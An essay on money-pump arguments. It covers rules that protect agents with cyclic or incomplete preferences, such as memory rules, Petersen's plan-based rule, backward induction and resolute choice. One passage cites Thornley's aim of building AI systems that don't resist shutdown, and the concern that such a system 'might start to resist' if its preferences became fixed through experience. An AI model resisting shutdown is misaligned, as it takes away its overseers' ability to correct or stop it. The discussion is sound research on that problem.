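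Status quo maintenance may also prevent little exploitation, because an agent with a preferential gap won't reliably accept the exploiter's offers even without the rule. Suppose the agent holds A and can't rank it against B. The exploiter gives it B in exchange for A, then offers to return A for B plus a small fee. Gustafsson points out that the agent may reasonably keep B, in which case the exploiter has only traded one item for another. An agent that settles such choices by tossing a coin would still pay to get A back about half the time it reached the second offer, so the rule does prevent some losses.

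What the agent gives up depends on whether good offers come directly or through intermediate trades. Mandler's claim that an agent who keeps the status quo unless it strictly prefers an offer won't end up with less than another trading strategy would have brought it seems too strong. Suppose one trader offers the castaway three bananas for a fish, and another sells fish for two bananas each. Taking both offers would leave the castaway a banana better off, but the rule blocks the first because the castaway doesn't strictly prefer three bananas to a fish. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Why Not Subagents* makes the same general objection to a short-sighted veto on trades. The castaway misses a gain but isn't exploited. An agent that remembered what it had given up could safely accept some of these swaps.

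### Selling insurance to a cautious trader

A reader of *Money pumping* raised both versions of the rule in the 2009 discussion. Assuming transitive preferences, the reader asked whether refusing to trade items one can't compare would leave one open to a pump. The reply was that it wouldn't, at least not to a strong one, but that calling things incomparable is often foolish. Keeping what one has is a poor policy when it is about to get worse, as when a house is flooding and its owner has to choose which belongings to save.

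The reader then suggested trading only when the new item was worth, say, 10 per cent more than the old one, instead of for any gain, because every exchange might go wrong and leave the trader with neither item. Someone agreed that this margin would prevent pumping but said it would mean passing up certain gains. This is true for the reader, whose preferences are transitive. A trader with cyclic preferences would be safe only if those preferences were weak enough for the margin to block.

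Armstrong thought the reader was still vulnerable if the 10 per cent figure was wrong, so he proposed the insurance for a hundred trades.

As an example of the attack, suppose the reader expects to make 100 trades of items worth $10 each and believes that one trade in ten will fail. The expected loss is $100, so a policy that covers it for $90 seems worth buying. If no trades fail, the seller keeps the $90. If 2 per cent fail, the seller pays out $20 on average and keeps $70. If the reader is right and 10 per cent fail, the seller pays out $100 on average and loses $10.

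The seller of insurance against failed trades profits from the buyer's reason for demanding a margin, even if the buyer's preferences are consistent. This makes selling the policy a case of meta-level arbitrage. It works only when the buyer overestimates the risk of a failed trade. A buyer who demands a margin out of habit, or because comparing items is tiring, has no reason to overpay for the insurance.

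Insurance may cost an agent with cyclic preferences more than the premium. Once insured, the agent no longer has a reason to demand a margin for risk. If it drops the margin, the exploiter can again charge the full $5 a swap, and a hundred insured trades are enough for 33 cycles.

Armstrong also described an attack in which the margin leads the reader to accept losses. Suppose the reader owes $100 and assumes that any exchange has a 10% chance of failing, which would leave them with neither the old liability nor the new one. They therefore value a swap for a liability of $110 at 0.9 × −$110, or −$99, and accept it. If trades never fail, ten such swaps, each raising the debt by a tenth, turn $100 into about $259. A rule of accepting only clear improvements would have blocked every swap. The attack works because the margin is based on a mistaken probability.

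Some cautious traders would reject the hundred-trade policy and still overpay for insurance. *Amtrak is evil* (2015), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes an argument that loss-averse people who judge each small gamble on its own overpay to insure single small risks. When they see many such bets together, they judge them sensibly and turn down the bundle. A seller therefore has to offer the policies one at a time, preferably while the customer is already buying something else, because marketing each one separately would cost too much. Unlike Armstrong's policy, this approach doesn't require the customer to be wrong about the odds.

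### Preferences too weak to charge for

A margin rule makes an agent decline swaps it would otherwise pay for. An agent could also escape the pump by having preferences that it would pay nothing to satisfy.

Gustafsson rules out such an agent by requiring that every strict preference be worth some small payment, a condition he calls Unidimensional Continuity of Preference. The condition concerns preferences, so an agent can satisfy it and still keep its money by following a rule that blocks the trade.

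The condition runs into difficulty when a preference is worth less than the smallest coin. Suppose the coffee drinker's preference for three lumps over one is worth half a cent. The drinker won't pay a whole cent, and there is no smaller coin. Gustafsson solves this in a footnote by replacing the certain fee with a chance of paying it. The exploiter could offer the swap with a one-in-ten chance of owing a cent, which costs the drinker a tenth of a cent on average. The exploiter then collects only some of the time but still risks nothing.

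*Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, a LessWrong post, argues that this doesn't close the gap entirely, because some probabilities are too small for an exploiter to physically produce. For example, nobody could toss enough coins to run a lottery with a chance of one divided by Graham's number. If an agent's cyclic preferences were too weak for it to pay even the smallest feasible chance of a loss, no exploiter could charge it for trading around the cycle.

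The poster admitted that probably nothing follows from this, because such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent between all three options. One reader thought a cheap lottery ticket would be enough in practice, with the agent owing a dollar only if the ticket won. The poster objected that even a one-in-a-billion chance might be too high for this agent, and that only the agent could decide.

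The amounts are tiny either way. If the agent did accept a one-in-a-billion chance of owing a dollar on each swap, and completed a three-swap cycle every second, it would lose less than ten cents a year on average.

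## Remembering what was given up

An agent following a margin rule compares only the item on offer with the item in hand, so it can't tell a cycle from a run of real improvements. An agent that remembers what it used to own can, and it could use that memory in two ways. Under a no-return rule, it refuses any trade that brings back something it has already held. Under a no-worse rule, it refuses anything it likes less than something it has already given up. Under either rule, the agent can always keep what it has.

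The no-return rule forbids almost exactly what defines a money pump. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) defines the victim of a money pump as someone who pays a fee and then faces a decision they have already faced. An agent that never goes back can't be a victim in that sense, but it can still lose money, because an exploiter can leave it worse off than when it began without returning it to an earlier decision.

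### Three films

Armstrong illustrated cyclic preferences with three films. He prefers *Twelve Monkeys* to *Akira*, *Akira* to David Attenborough's *Life in the Undergrowth*, and *Life in the Undergrowth* to *Twelve Monkeys*. Suppose a viewer with these tastes owns *Life in the Undergrowth* on DVD, and an exploiter charges $1 per swap. (The prices here and in the later examples about the viewer are invented.)

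Under the no-return rule, the viewer pays $1 for *Akira* and another $1 for *Twelve Monkeys*. The exploiter then offers *Life in the Undergrowth* again, and the viewer refuses. This stops the pump, but the viewer has already spent $2 to exchange a film for one they like less. If a friend now offered to swap the films back for free, the viewer would have to refuse that as well.

Under the no-worse rule, the viewer pays $1 for *Akira* and then stops. Although *Twelve Monkeys* is better than *Akira*, it is worse than *Life in the Undergrowth*, which the viewer has already given up. The same thing happens whichever film the viewer starts with.

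| Film at the start | Final film under the no-return rule | Final film under the no-worse rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Life in the Undergrowth* | *Twelve Monkeys*, after two swaps | *Akira*, after one swap |
| *Twelve Monkeys* | *Akira*, after two swaps | *Life in the Undergrowth*, after one swap |
| *Akira* | *Life in the Undergrowth*, after two swaps | *Twelve Monkeys*, after one swap |

The viewer always ends up with a film they like less than the original under the no-return rule, and one they like more under the no-worse rule. Under both, the final film depends on the first, so whoever gives the viewer their first film also decides which one they end up with. Armstrong noticed the same dependence in stopping just before the cycle closes, and counted it as a reason to sort out one's preferences beforehand.

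Like Mr. S. with his three jobs, the viewer will always prefer another film to the one they hold. A rule can only stop them from paying to end up worse off than when they started.

For the no-worse rule to do this, the viewer has to compare each film together with the money left. Suppose the viewer would pay at most $5 to have *Akira* instead of *Life in the Undergrowth*. Then having *Akira* and $6 less is worse than having *Life in the Undergrowth* and all the money, so the rule blocks it. The fees for getting from *Life in the Undergrowth* to *Akira* therefore can't add up to more than $5, however many films the viewer trades through. The no-return rule sets a cruder limit. An agent that trades among 100 goods and never takes one back can make at most 99 trades, but it may pay the full fee on each.

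The no-return rule also depends on what counts as the same thing. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the last swap gives the agent a slightly worse version of its original good, such as the same good with less money. Someone who applied the rule literally would not count this as a return. The viewer could decide to ignore money, but then the exploiter could scratch the case. The no-worse rule still forbids accepting the scratched copy, because it is worse than the clean one the viewer gave up.

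### Offers the agent refused

An agent could extend the no-worse rule to options it refused as well as those it gave up. Suppose it prefers A-plus to A but can't rank either against B. It holds B, refuses A-plus, and later swaps B for A, so it ends up with A when it could have had A-plus. The agent never owned A-plus, so the rule would have prevented this only if the agent had kept a list of refused offers as well as former possessions.

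The longer list harms the viewer, whose preferences are cyclic. Suppose the viewer stops at *Akira* and refuses *Twelve Monkeys*, and a friend then offers an identical copy of *Akira* with a dollar in the case. The viewer would still rather have *Twelve Monkeys* than *Akira* and a dollar, so the extended rule makes them turn down the free dollar.

A shop could also use the longer list for meta-level arbitrage. Suppose the viewer rents *Akira* from one shop, and a rival is about to offer *Twelve Monkeys* on better terms. The first shop offers to exchange *Akira* for *Life in the Undergrowth*, knowing that the viewer will refuse because they like *Akira* more. *Life in the Undergrowth* is now on the list, and since the viewer prefers it to *Twelve Monkeys*, they must also refuse the rival's offer and stay with the first shop.

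Neither problem arises if the agent's strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the agent holds X, which is no worse than anything on its list, and is offered Y, which it prefers to X. The rule could block Y only if something on the list, Z, were better than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be better than X, which contradicts the assumption that nothing on the list is. An agent with transitive preferences can therefore keep the longer list and still accept every offer that it strictly prefers to what it has.

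### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed the extended no-worse rule in 2023 for agents with incomplete preferences. In one of his examples, a person can't rank a long-lost wedding album against either a Fabergé egg or the egg plus a dollar. Someone who starts with the egg and a dollar might therefore swap both for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer.

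Status quo maintenance prevents this by making the owner refuse the first swap. The no-worse rule allows the first swap but blocks the second, because it would leave the owner with only the egg, which is worse than the egg and dollar they started with. The owner keeps the album, which is not worse than the egg and dollar.

Allowing the first swap can be valuable. Status quo maintenance kept the castaway from selling a fish for three bananas and buying another for two, but the no-worse rule allows both trades. If the buyer pays only two bananas and the seller charges three, a castaway who starts with one fish and five bananas may still sell the fish. Buying it back would leave one fish and four bananas, which is worse than the original stock, so the rule forbids it and the castaway ends up with seven bananas and no fish.

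In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents*, Thornley objected to a short-sighted veto because an agent that could trade A for B and then B for A-plus would never make the first trade. The no-worse rule permits both trades, but it depends only on what the agent has already given up, so it gives the agent no reason to make them.

Thornley argued that the rule never requires such an agent to act against its preferences. He assumed that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance which trades will come, and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A to reach a later choice between B and C. If B is worse than A, the rule tells the agent to take C. This would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, both B and C would be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have taken A. The same reasoning works with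 more options.

He concluded that money pumps don't give an agent reason to complete its preferences. He was arguing against writers on AI who held that any sufficiently capable system must behave as though it maximised expected utility, which an agent with gaps in its preferences doesn't do.

The argument seems right for the egg and the album, but it doesn't apply to the viewer. The owner of the album doesn't prefer the egg and can refuse it without regret. The viewer has to turn down *Twelve Monkeys* despite preferring it to *Akira*.

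### Petersen's version for plans

Petersen formalized the idea in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, posted on LessWrong in 2023. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if they never permit it to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. An agent that is both is invulnerable. The egg's owner is already unexploitable, since nothing compels the second swap, but needs a further rule to be opportunistic.

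Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to plans instead of single goods. The agent first removes any available plan that it likes less than another available plan. It then removes any plan that it regards as exactly as good as one it has removed. For example, suppose a diner likes curry more than soup, finds soup and pasta equally good, and can't rank pasta against curry. The diner should drop the soup and then the pasta. Finally, the agent excludes any remaining plan that it used to rank below another acceptable plan.

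The owner of the egg and the dollar has three plans: keep them, swap once and stop at the album, or swap twice and end with the egg alone. The owner rules out swapping twice because it is worse than keeping the egg and the dollar. Once the owner holds the album, the egg alone is not worse than any option still available, so the owner can rule out the second swap only by remembering that the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar.

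An owner who starts with only the egg might be able to trade it for the album, and then trade the album for the egg and a dollar. Under Petersen's rule, this owner rejects the plan to keep the egg, and so ends up with either the album or the egg and a dollar. The rule secures the gain that the no-worse rule only permits, but it requires the agent to know which trades are coming.

Petersen proved that an agent that revises its plans in this way at every step never carries out a plan that it ranked below another available one. This holds even when chance events occur, as long as the agent's preferences over plans stay the same and the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards. The condition about probabilities isn't needed if the agent also looks ahead using backward induction. Petersen also showed that an agent that uses backward induction without checking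 its earlier rankings can still carry out a plan that it ranked below another available one.

The proofs require only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. This condition, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, is weaker than full transitivity. The viewer's preferences form such a cycle, so none of these guarantees apply to the viewer.

John Wentworth and David Lorell had argued the opposite in *Why Not Subagents*. Wentworth had once defended an agent that would not trade anchovy pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for anchovy. He later decided that incomplete preferences do lead an agent to follow a strategy that it could improve by committing in advance to some trades it would otherwise refuse. He also suspected that Thornley's examples worked only because they contained so few trades, and that in a larger world an agent would lose much less by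 refusing to trade without a strict improvement.

Petersen answered that the proofs put no limit on the number of trades. That answer seems sufficient for an agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality, because it has no better plan to commit to. But an agent that only keeps what it has may well gain from committing to a plan, as the castaway would have.

### Choices that depend on the past

Suppose two people with the same tastes own the same wedding album. One inherited it, and the other swapped an egg and a dollar for it. If someone offers each of them an egg for the album, the no-worse rule allows the heir to accept but requires the other owner to refuse. Gustafsson's principle of decision-tree separability rules out treating them differently, because both have the same options from now on and refusing the egg doesn't bring the dollar back.

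The owner of the album can reply that refusing isn't a sacrifice either. The owner has no preference between the album and the egg, and a habit of breaking such ties by looking at the past prevents losses. The viewer can't give that reply, because refusing *Twelve Monkeys* is a sacrifice. One participant in the discussion of *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* rejected separability altogether, arguing that agents do better in some decision problems by violating it. If that is right, the viewer may have a good reason to make the sacrifice.

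Economists express separability in the maxim that bygones are bygones, and usually assume that people follow it. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005), in *Are bygones bygones?*, tested this assumption with 377 people, mostly students. Each participant made at most one decision for real money, between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14. Some faced the choice at once, while others first faced a 75% risk of elimination. They either picked one square from eight, of which six were losing squares, or picked six squares from eight, of which only one was a losing square.

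That left 48 people who chose without any earlier risk, 50 who had survived a single pick and 46 who had survived six. About half of them took the gamble, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. With groups of this size, the experiment was likely to detect only a large effect. By a rough calculation, the share of gamblers in two groups had to differ by nearly 30 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result is a reason to doubt that people's choices shift with whatever happened before, but it is little evidence about whether they remember what they traded away, because the participants had been lucky and had not given anything up.

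A backward-looking rule might also gradually fill the gaps in an agent's preferences. Suppose the owner chooses the album over the egg and a dollar, and then someone unexpectedly offers the egg alone. The owner will refuse it every time, as though they preferred the album to the egg. Petersen calls this trammelling. This effect matters to Petersen because Thornley wanted to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that don't resist being switched off, and a system that lost its gaps through experience might start to resist.

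Petersen answers that the gaps never close completely. We can sort the options into classes so that the agent can rank any two options from the same class but no two from different classes. Eggs with different amounts of money would form one class, and albums with different amounts of money another. The choice between the best egg option and the best album option remains open however many offers the agent receives.

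Wentworth objected in the comments that the agent in effect picks a complete set of preferences at the start and then follows it, which would be no better for Thornley's purpose. Petersen replied that choosing B over A-plus once doesn't reveal a preference for B, because the agent might choose A-plus if it faced the same options again. An observer can't treat the agent as indifferent either, because an indifferent agent would always choose B with a bonus over A-plus, and this one may not. The reply shows that the agent still has gaps in its preferences, but it doesn't resolve Wentworth's worry about how the agent behaves once it has settled on a plan. Petersen agreed that Thornley's proposal needs further conditions to deal with that.

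### When chance intervenes

The no-worse rule fails against the money pump with the die and the switch if the agent remembers its old positions exactly as they were. Before noon, it gave up a 34% chance of $24,000. After the die comes up 12, the exploiter offers it $24,000 for certain in return for a second cent. This is far better than a 34% chance, so the rule allows the trade, and the agent pays twice. A no-return rule does better here if the agent remembers its old position as "the switch on A" and not as a particular gamble.

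An agent can repair the no-worse rule by asking what each thing it gave up would be worth now. If it had left the switch alone, it would have $24,000 and both cents. Making the second payment would leave it with $24,000 and neither cent, so it refuses. The repaired rule also lets someone who held a lottery ticket worth $100 and lost the draw accept a gift of $50, which the original rule would absurdly forbid because the ticket used to be worth more. The repair takes extra work, though, because the agent has to keep track of what everything it has traded away would now be worth.

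Even then, an agent with incomplete preferences can lose a gamble it wanted to keep. In an invented example, the agent thinks an orange is worth between a quarter of an apple and four apples. It holds a ticket for a coin toss. On heads it gains two apples and loses an orange, and on tails it gains two oranges and loses an apple. On average the ticket brings half an apple and half an orange, so the agent is better off with it at any exchange rate in that range. But the agent can't rank either result against the fruit it has now.

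After the toss, the exploiter offers to reverse the result. The agent has no preference and might accept whether the coin fell heads or tails. If it would accept in both cases, it is certain to end up with the original basket, although it preferred the ticket. The no-worse rule doesn't help, because the ticket has turned into the result that the agent is trading away. The agent needs to compare plans, as Petersen's rule requires, since the plan of reversing both results is worse than the plan of reversing neither. It also has to remember which plan it chose. Reversing only heads is acceptable, and so is reversing only tails, so an agent that forgets its plan may reverse whichever result comes up.

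Some theorists would deny that the agent should prefer the ticket. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) defends the principle that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The ticket fails that condition, so the agent would lose nothing by giving it up. The paper proves that this principle conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, and suggests giving up independence. But Armstrong's proof relies on independence to protect agents from weak pumps, so an agent that gives up independence may need another way to guard against them.

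Uncertainty about the odds creates a further risk. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on an urn with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. The economist Daniel Ellsberg made this aversion to ambiguity famous. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that under general conditions, people with this attitude will give up, for no gain, something they could have kept for free. Their argument assumes very little about the agent, and doesn't assume that it expects to choose rationally after an irrational choice. A record of what it could have kept might warn the agent in time, but only if the agent lets the record influence its choice.

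### Safe behaviour without a ranking

Robin Cubitt, one of the economists behind the experiment on bygones, had earlier worked with Robert Sugden on a formal definition of invulnerability to money pumps, which they published in 2001. An agent that never trades would satisfy this definition, so they added a requirement they called maximal opportunism, which concerns how fully the agent takes advantage of what others offer. They showed that behaviour can meet both requirements without satisfying any of the standard consistency assumptions.

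The viewer is a simplified example of how this is possible. Suppose they follow the no-worse rule, counting only films they have given up and always including money in the comparison. Then no exploiter can return them to an earlier film with less money. They also accept any offer of the film they already hold plus a dollar. Yet with the same three films, they end up with *Akira*, *Life in the Undergrowth* or *Twelve Monkeys*, depending on where they start, and no single ranking produces all three results. The viewer does miss some gains that lie beyond a forbidden swap, so the example is weaker than Cubitt and Sugden's result, in which the agent is also maximally opportunist.

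Cubitt and Sugden identified two additional conditions that restore much of the standard theory. If a maximally opportunist agent meets both, its choices fit a single ranking of the options and obey the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, an agent that would prefer one option whether or not some event occurs should prefer that option before finding out. The agent with the die and the switch violates it by paying for B before the roll, although no result of the roll would make it prefer B.

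The threat of losing money doesn't establish the two additional conditions, so a philosopher who wants to show that inconsistent preferences are irrational has to defend them separately, though an agent that only wants to keep its money can ignore them.

### A short memory

All of this assumes that the agent remembers everything it has given up. An agent that remembers only the last k possessions it gave up is vulnerable to an exploiter who knows k. The argument for this claim, including its figures, is the author's own.

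Suppose the viewer follows the no-worse rule, would pay up to $5 for each preferred film, and remembers the last 20 things they gave up. They start with *Life in the Undergrowth* and buy *Akira*. The exploiter can't sell them *Twelve Monkeys* yet, because the viewer still remembers giving up *Life in the Undergrowth*. So the exploiter offers to exchange *Akira* for an identical copy with a sticker worth one cent to the viewer, then for a copy with two stickers, and so on up to 20. The viewer accepts each offer. After 20 of these trades, their memory contains only versions of *Akira*, and they are willing to pay for *Twelve Monkeys*.

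The exploiter gets the stickers back with the last copy of *Akira*, so the fillers only take time and slightly reduce the fees, because the viewer gives up 20 cents' worth of stickers with each film. The exploiter can charge almost $4.80 for *Twelve Monkeys*, then run another 20 fillers before selling *Life in the Undergrowth* and 20 more before selling *Akira*. A full cycle takes 63 trades and earns almost $14.40, compared with $15 from a viewer with no memory.

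In general, if each filler is worth c to the viewer and each preferred film is worth v, the exploiter can take up to

3 × (v − k × c)

per cycle. With one-cent stickers, the viewer would need to remember 500 items to make the pump worthless. With stickers worth a tenth of a cent, they would need to remember 5,000. The no-return rule has the same weakness, since the viewer can only refuse to take back films that they remember owning.

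The fillers also work on an owner who has incomplete preferences and remembers only recent trades. After exchanging the egg and a dollar for the album, the owner accepts a series of slightly better albums and forgets the dollar. The owner may then accept the egg alone, but doesn't have to. If they do, the exploiter can sell them back the missing dollar's worth of value and start again.

But this owner can defend themselves with a very short list if they choose what to remember. If their strict preferences are transitive, anything worse than a modest album is also worse than a better one, so they can forget the modest album once they have given up a better one. They need only one entry for the best egg they have given up and one for the best album. The egg and the dollar stay on the list however many fillers there are, because a new album can replace only an older album.

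The viewer can't shorten their list in the same way. Although *Akira* is better than *Life in the Undergrowth*, they need to remember both, because *Twelve Monkeys* is better than *Akira* but worse than *Life in the Undergrowth*. If they remembered only *Akira*, they would have no reason to refuse *Twelve Monkeys*. With 100 goods and enough cycles among them, the viewer might need to remember any of the earlier goods to refuse a later trade.

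## Looking ahead and keeping to a plan

An agent that knows which offers are coming doesn't need to remember old ones. It can work out where the offers lead and refuse before they do any harm. Schick proposed this defence in 1986, writing that someone who sees what is in store for him "need not act as if he wore blinders". In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Wlodek Rabinowicz makes the idea precise with backward induction, in which the agent plans from the last choice to the first, using its predictions of later choices to make earlier ones.

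Suppose the coffee drinker holds the one-lump cup, and an exploiter announces three swaps, first for three lumps, then for two, then for one again. Only the last swap costs a cent, and refusing any swap ends the series. At the last swap, the drinker would be holding two lumps and would pay the cent. Accepting two lumps therefore means ending up with the original cup and a cent less. The drinker would rather have three lumps than that, so they would refuse the second swap. This means that if they accept three lumps now, they will keep them. They prefer three lumps to one, so they make the first swap, which is free, and stop there.

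Rabinowicz shows that the defence works for cycles of any length and any number of rounds, provided a refusal ends the series. An agent that makes the first trade has correctly predicted what it will end up with, so it must prefer that outcome to what it has.

### Repeating a refused offer

Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that foresight was enough to protect an agent with cyclic preferences, but in the autumn of 1997 he found a way for an exploiter to get around that foresight. The exploiter makes three offers whatever the agent does, repeating an offer if the agent refuses it and moving on to the next swap in the cycle if the agent accepts.

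Whichever cup the drinker holds when the last offer comes, they will prefer the one on offer and accept. So at the offer before that, accepting will leave them one step further around the cycle than refusing, with a cup they prefer. The same reasoning applies to the first offer, which is three lumps. If the drinker accepts, they will go all the way around and finish with one lump and a cent less. If they refuse, they will make only two swaps and finish with two lumps. They prefer one lump to two, even at the cost of a cent, so they accept every offer and pay for a cup they could have kept by refusing all three. Rabinowicz's proof covers any number of rounds, as long as the fees never outweigh the preferences.

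Critics of backward induction object that it requires an agent to trust itself to choose well even after it has made a mistake. By the reasoning above, refusing three lumps at the start would be a mistake, so the drinker can work out what refusing leads to only by predicting the choices of someone who has just made a mistake. Rabinowicz thought that in a short series, an agent with firm confidence in itself could dismiss a slip as isolated. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), answered that two slips in a row would be quite a coincidence, and that a less confident agent might stop trusting itself after just one.

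Expecting to choose badly later can keep the drinker from losing a cent, but not necessarily from ending up with a worse cup. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes an agent that expects to choose badly if it accepts the opening offer, and so to end up with three lumps. If it refuses, it expects to choose well and end up with two. It prefers two lumps to three, so it refuses. A drinker who reasoned this way would pay nothing but would finish with two lumps, which they like less than the one they started with.

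### Trades that look good whatever comes next

Dougherty designed a money pump that doesn't need backward induction. In it, Jones owns a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. However much ice cream she has, she prefers a pint of strawberry to one of vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. A seller offers her three swaps of a pint each. She can give vanilla and a small fee for strawberry, then strawberry for chocolate, then chocolate for vanilla. Refusing one swap doesn't cancel the others.

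| What Jones does later | If she has swapped vanilla for strawberry | If she has refused that swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes both remaining swaps | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less the fee | 2 vanilla, 1 chocolate |
| Only swaps strawberry for chocolate | 1 strawberry, 2 chocolate, less the fee | 1 vanilla, 2 chocolate |
| Only swaps chocolate for vanilla | 1 vanilla, 2 strawberry, less the fee | 2 vanilla, 1 strawberry |
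| Makes neither | 2 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less the fee | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate |

In every row, swapping gets Jones a pint of strawberry instead of a pint of vanilla and the fee, and she prefers the strawberry. Similar comparisons favour the other two swaps. She therefore makes all three swaps, whatever she expects to do later, and ends up with her original ice cream and less money.

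As Dougherty admits, the argument doesn't apply to someone whose preferences stop being cyclic once she owns two pints or more. It also assumes that Jones's choice now has no effect on her later choices. If refusing at the start would cause her to refuse everything, and accepting would cause her to accept everything, she would be choosing between keeping her three pints without paying the fee and ending up with the same three pints after paying it. Most protective rules are designed to violate this assumption by making later refusals depend on earlier trades.

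Dougherty lets Jones name her own fee, and the philosopher Caspar Hare noticed that this creates a loophole. Jones could pay $1 in the first round, 50 cents in the second, 25 cents in the third, and so on, and never lose more than $2 in total. Dougherty closes the loophole by holding her to the price she named first. Real buyers can still limit their losses without looking ahead by halving the most they will pay a seller each time, though honest sellers will soon stop accepting their offers.

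### Paying to end the series

In *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, Rabinowicz (2001) describes a series of swaps in which foresight is self-defeating even if the agent doesn't trust itself after a mistake. For example, a coffee drinker starts with one lump of sugar and can swap it for two, then two for three, then three for one plus a small bonus. Refusing any swap ends the series. The drinker would refuse the last swap, so they would refuse the second, and so they refuse the first. They miss the bonus they would have got by accepting every swap, but they don't lose any money.

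*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) replaces the missing bonus with a payment. The drinker again starts with the one-lump cup, but now accepting an offer ends the series and refusing continues it.

| Offer | If the drinker accepts | If the drinker refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay a cent to keep the one-lump cup | One lump and a cent less | The offer of two lumps follows |
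| Swap one lump for two | Two lumps | The offer of three lumps follows |
| Swap one lump for three | Three lumps | One lump, with nothing paid |

At the last offer, the drinker would take three lumps over one. If they refused two lumps, they would therefore end up with three. They prefer two, so they would accept two. If they refused to pay the cent, they would therefore end up with two lumps, and they prefer one lump even with a cent less. So they pay the cent at once for a cup that they already have.

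Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the series, so the drinker never has to predict what they would do after a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz prove this by supposing that refusing to pay were rational and deriving a contradiction. After refusing, the drinker would still trust themselves to choose rationally later. When offered two lumps, they would accept, because they would expect to take three lumps if they refused, and they like three less than two. But they would rather pay a cent and have one lump than have two lumps for free, so refusing to pay can't be rational.

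A longer series of offers can raise the payment. The exploiter first offers to let the drinker keep the one-lump cup for $1,000,000.02. If the drinker refuses, the next offer is two lumps for $1,000,000.01, then three lumps for $1,000,000.00, and so on around the cycle, with the price falling by a cent each time. If the drinker would always pay one more cent for the cup they prefer, however high the price, backward induction leads them to accept the first offer. Few coffee drinkers have preferences like that. The exploiter would also have to announce 100,000,002 offers, which would take more than three years at one a second. Taking about $10 would require only about 1,000 offers.

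Oddly, a short-sighted drinker escapes this pump. Someone who judges each offer as if it were the last won't pay a cent for their own cup or exchange one lump for two, but will take three. An exploiter therefore needs to know how far ahead the drinker looks. The table gives the drinker's final cup in each pump, and the last column adds the no-worse rule.

| Pump | Looks at this offer only | Looks at this offer and the next | Looks at all three offers | This offer only, plus the no-worse rule |
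| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal ends the series | One lump, a cent less | One lump | Three lumps | Three lumps |
| Exploiter repeats refused offers | One lump, a cent less | One lump, a cent less | One lump, a cent less | Three lumps |
| Payment comes first | Three lumps | Two lumps | One lump, a cent less | Three lumps |

Looking further ahead doesn't steadily improve the result. The drinker who judges one offer at a time and remembers what they gave up does at least as well in every row as the one who foresees everything.

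### Counting trades and expecting refusals

A rule of one trade per partner stops the pump with repeated offers, because the drinker takes three lumps and then stops trading with that partner. It doesn't stop the pump in which the payment comes first. No path through that series contains more than one trade, so the rule never blocks anything. The drinker's predictions stay the same, so they still pay, and the exploiter goes on the list only afterwards. The rule still limits the loss to one fee per partner, but in the long version of the pump a single fee can be very large.

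Gustafsson and Rabinowicz discuss an older design by John Cantwell that also needs just one trade. The agent picks one of three packages, each containing an item and an offer to replace it for a fee. Whichever package it picks, it pays for something it could have got for free with another package. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz don't regard this as exploitation, since the agent may end up better off than before and it isn't clear that anyone profits.

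Whether the drinker pays up front depends on what they expect to do later. If they are sure they would refuse three lumps at the end, they would also refuse two, because that would leave them with one, which they prefer. They would then get one lump without paying, so they keep their cent. If they are sure only that they would refuse two lumps, refusing to pay leads to three lumps, which they prefer to paying for one. A single later refusal is enough to stop them from paying, as long as they can predict it. A drinker who has adopted a rule but expects to break it will still pay.

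A rule that counted offers instead of trades would make such a refusal possible. A drinker who hears only one offer from each partner can refuse to pay and leave with their cup. But an honest café couldn't make a second suggestion if the drinker didn't like the first.

Another simple rule is never to accept a worse version of what one already has. Under this rule, the drinker refuses to pay for the one-lump cup, but foresight still leads them to take two lumps to avoid ending up with three. The exploiter can charge the cent for the two-lump cup instead.

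### Resolute choice

A drinker who follows the rule "never finish a pump" refuses any trade that would leave them with a worse version of something they could have had. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed a more general form of this rule, resolute choice, in a 1990 book. A resolute agent considers every outcome a plan could reach, picks one it judges worth choosing, and carries out the plan even if it would choose differently at a later step considered alone. When the payment comes first, a resolute drinker can plan to refuse everything and keep one lump or to wait for three lumps, but won't plan to pay for a cup they can have free.

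Choosing a plan may be hard for someone with cyclic preferences, for the same reason Mr. S. can't settle on a job. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can still judge some option in the whole set worth choosing, and vicious if not. In a vicious cycle, no plan is justified. McClennen avoids the difficulty by assuming that a rational agent always finds something acceptable. The drinker could also pick at random, as Levy suggested, from the cups that carry no fee.

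It is also unclear why an agent should carry out its plan when the time comes. In his book, McClennen said that adopting a plan changes how the agent later judges its options. He then suggested that a plan might rule out deviating, or that the agent might have a further preference for being steadfast. In 1997 he admitted that he had no account that fully satisfied him. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six accounts and rejects them all.

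| How the agent keeps to its plan | Gustafsson's objection |
| --- | --- |
| It acts against its preference at the time | Its preferences already cover everything it cares about, so this is irrational |
| It changes its preferences to fit the plan | If it needs new preferences to be safe, the old ones still seem irrational |
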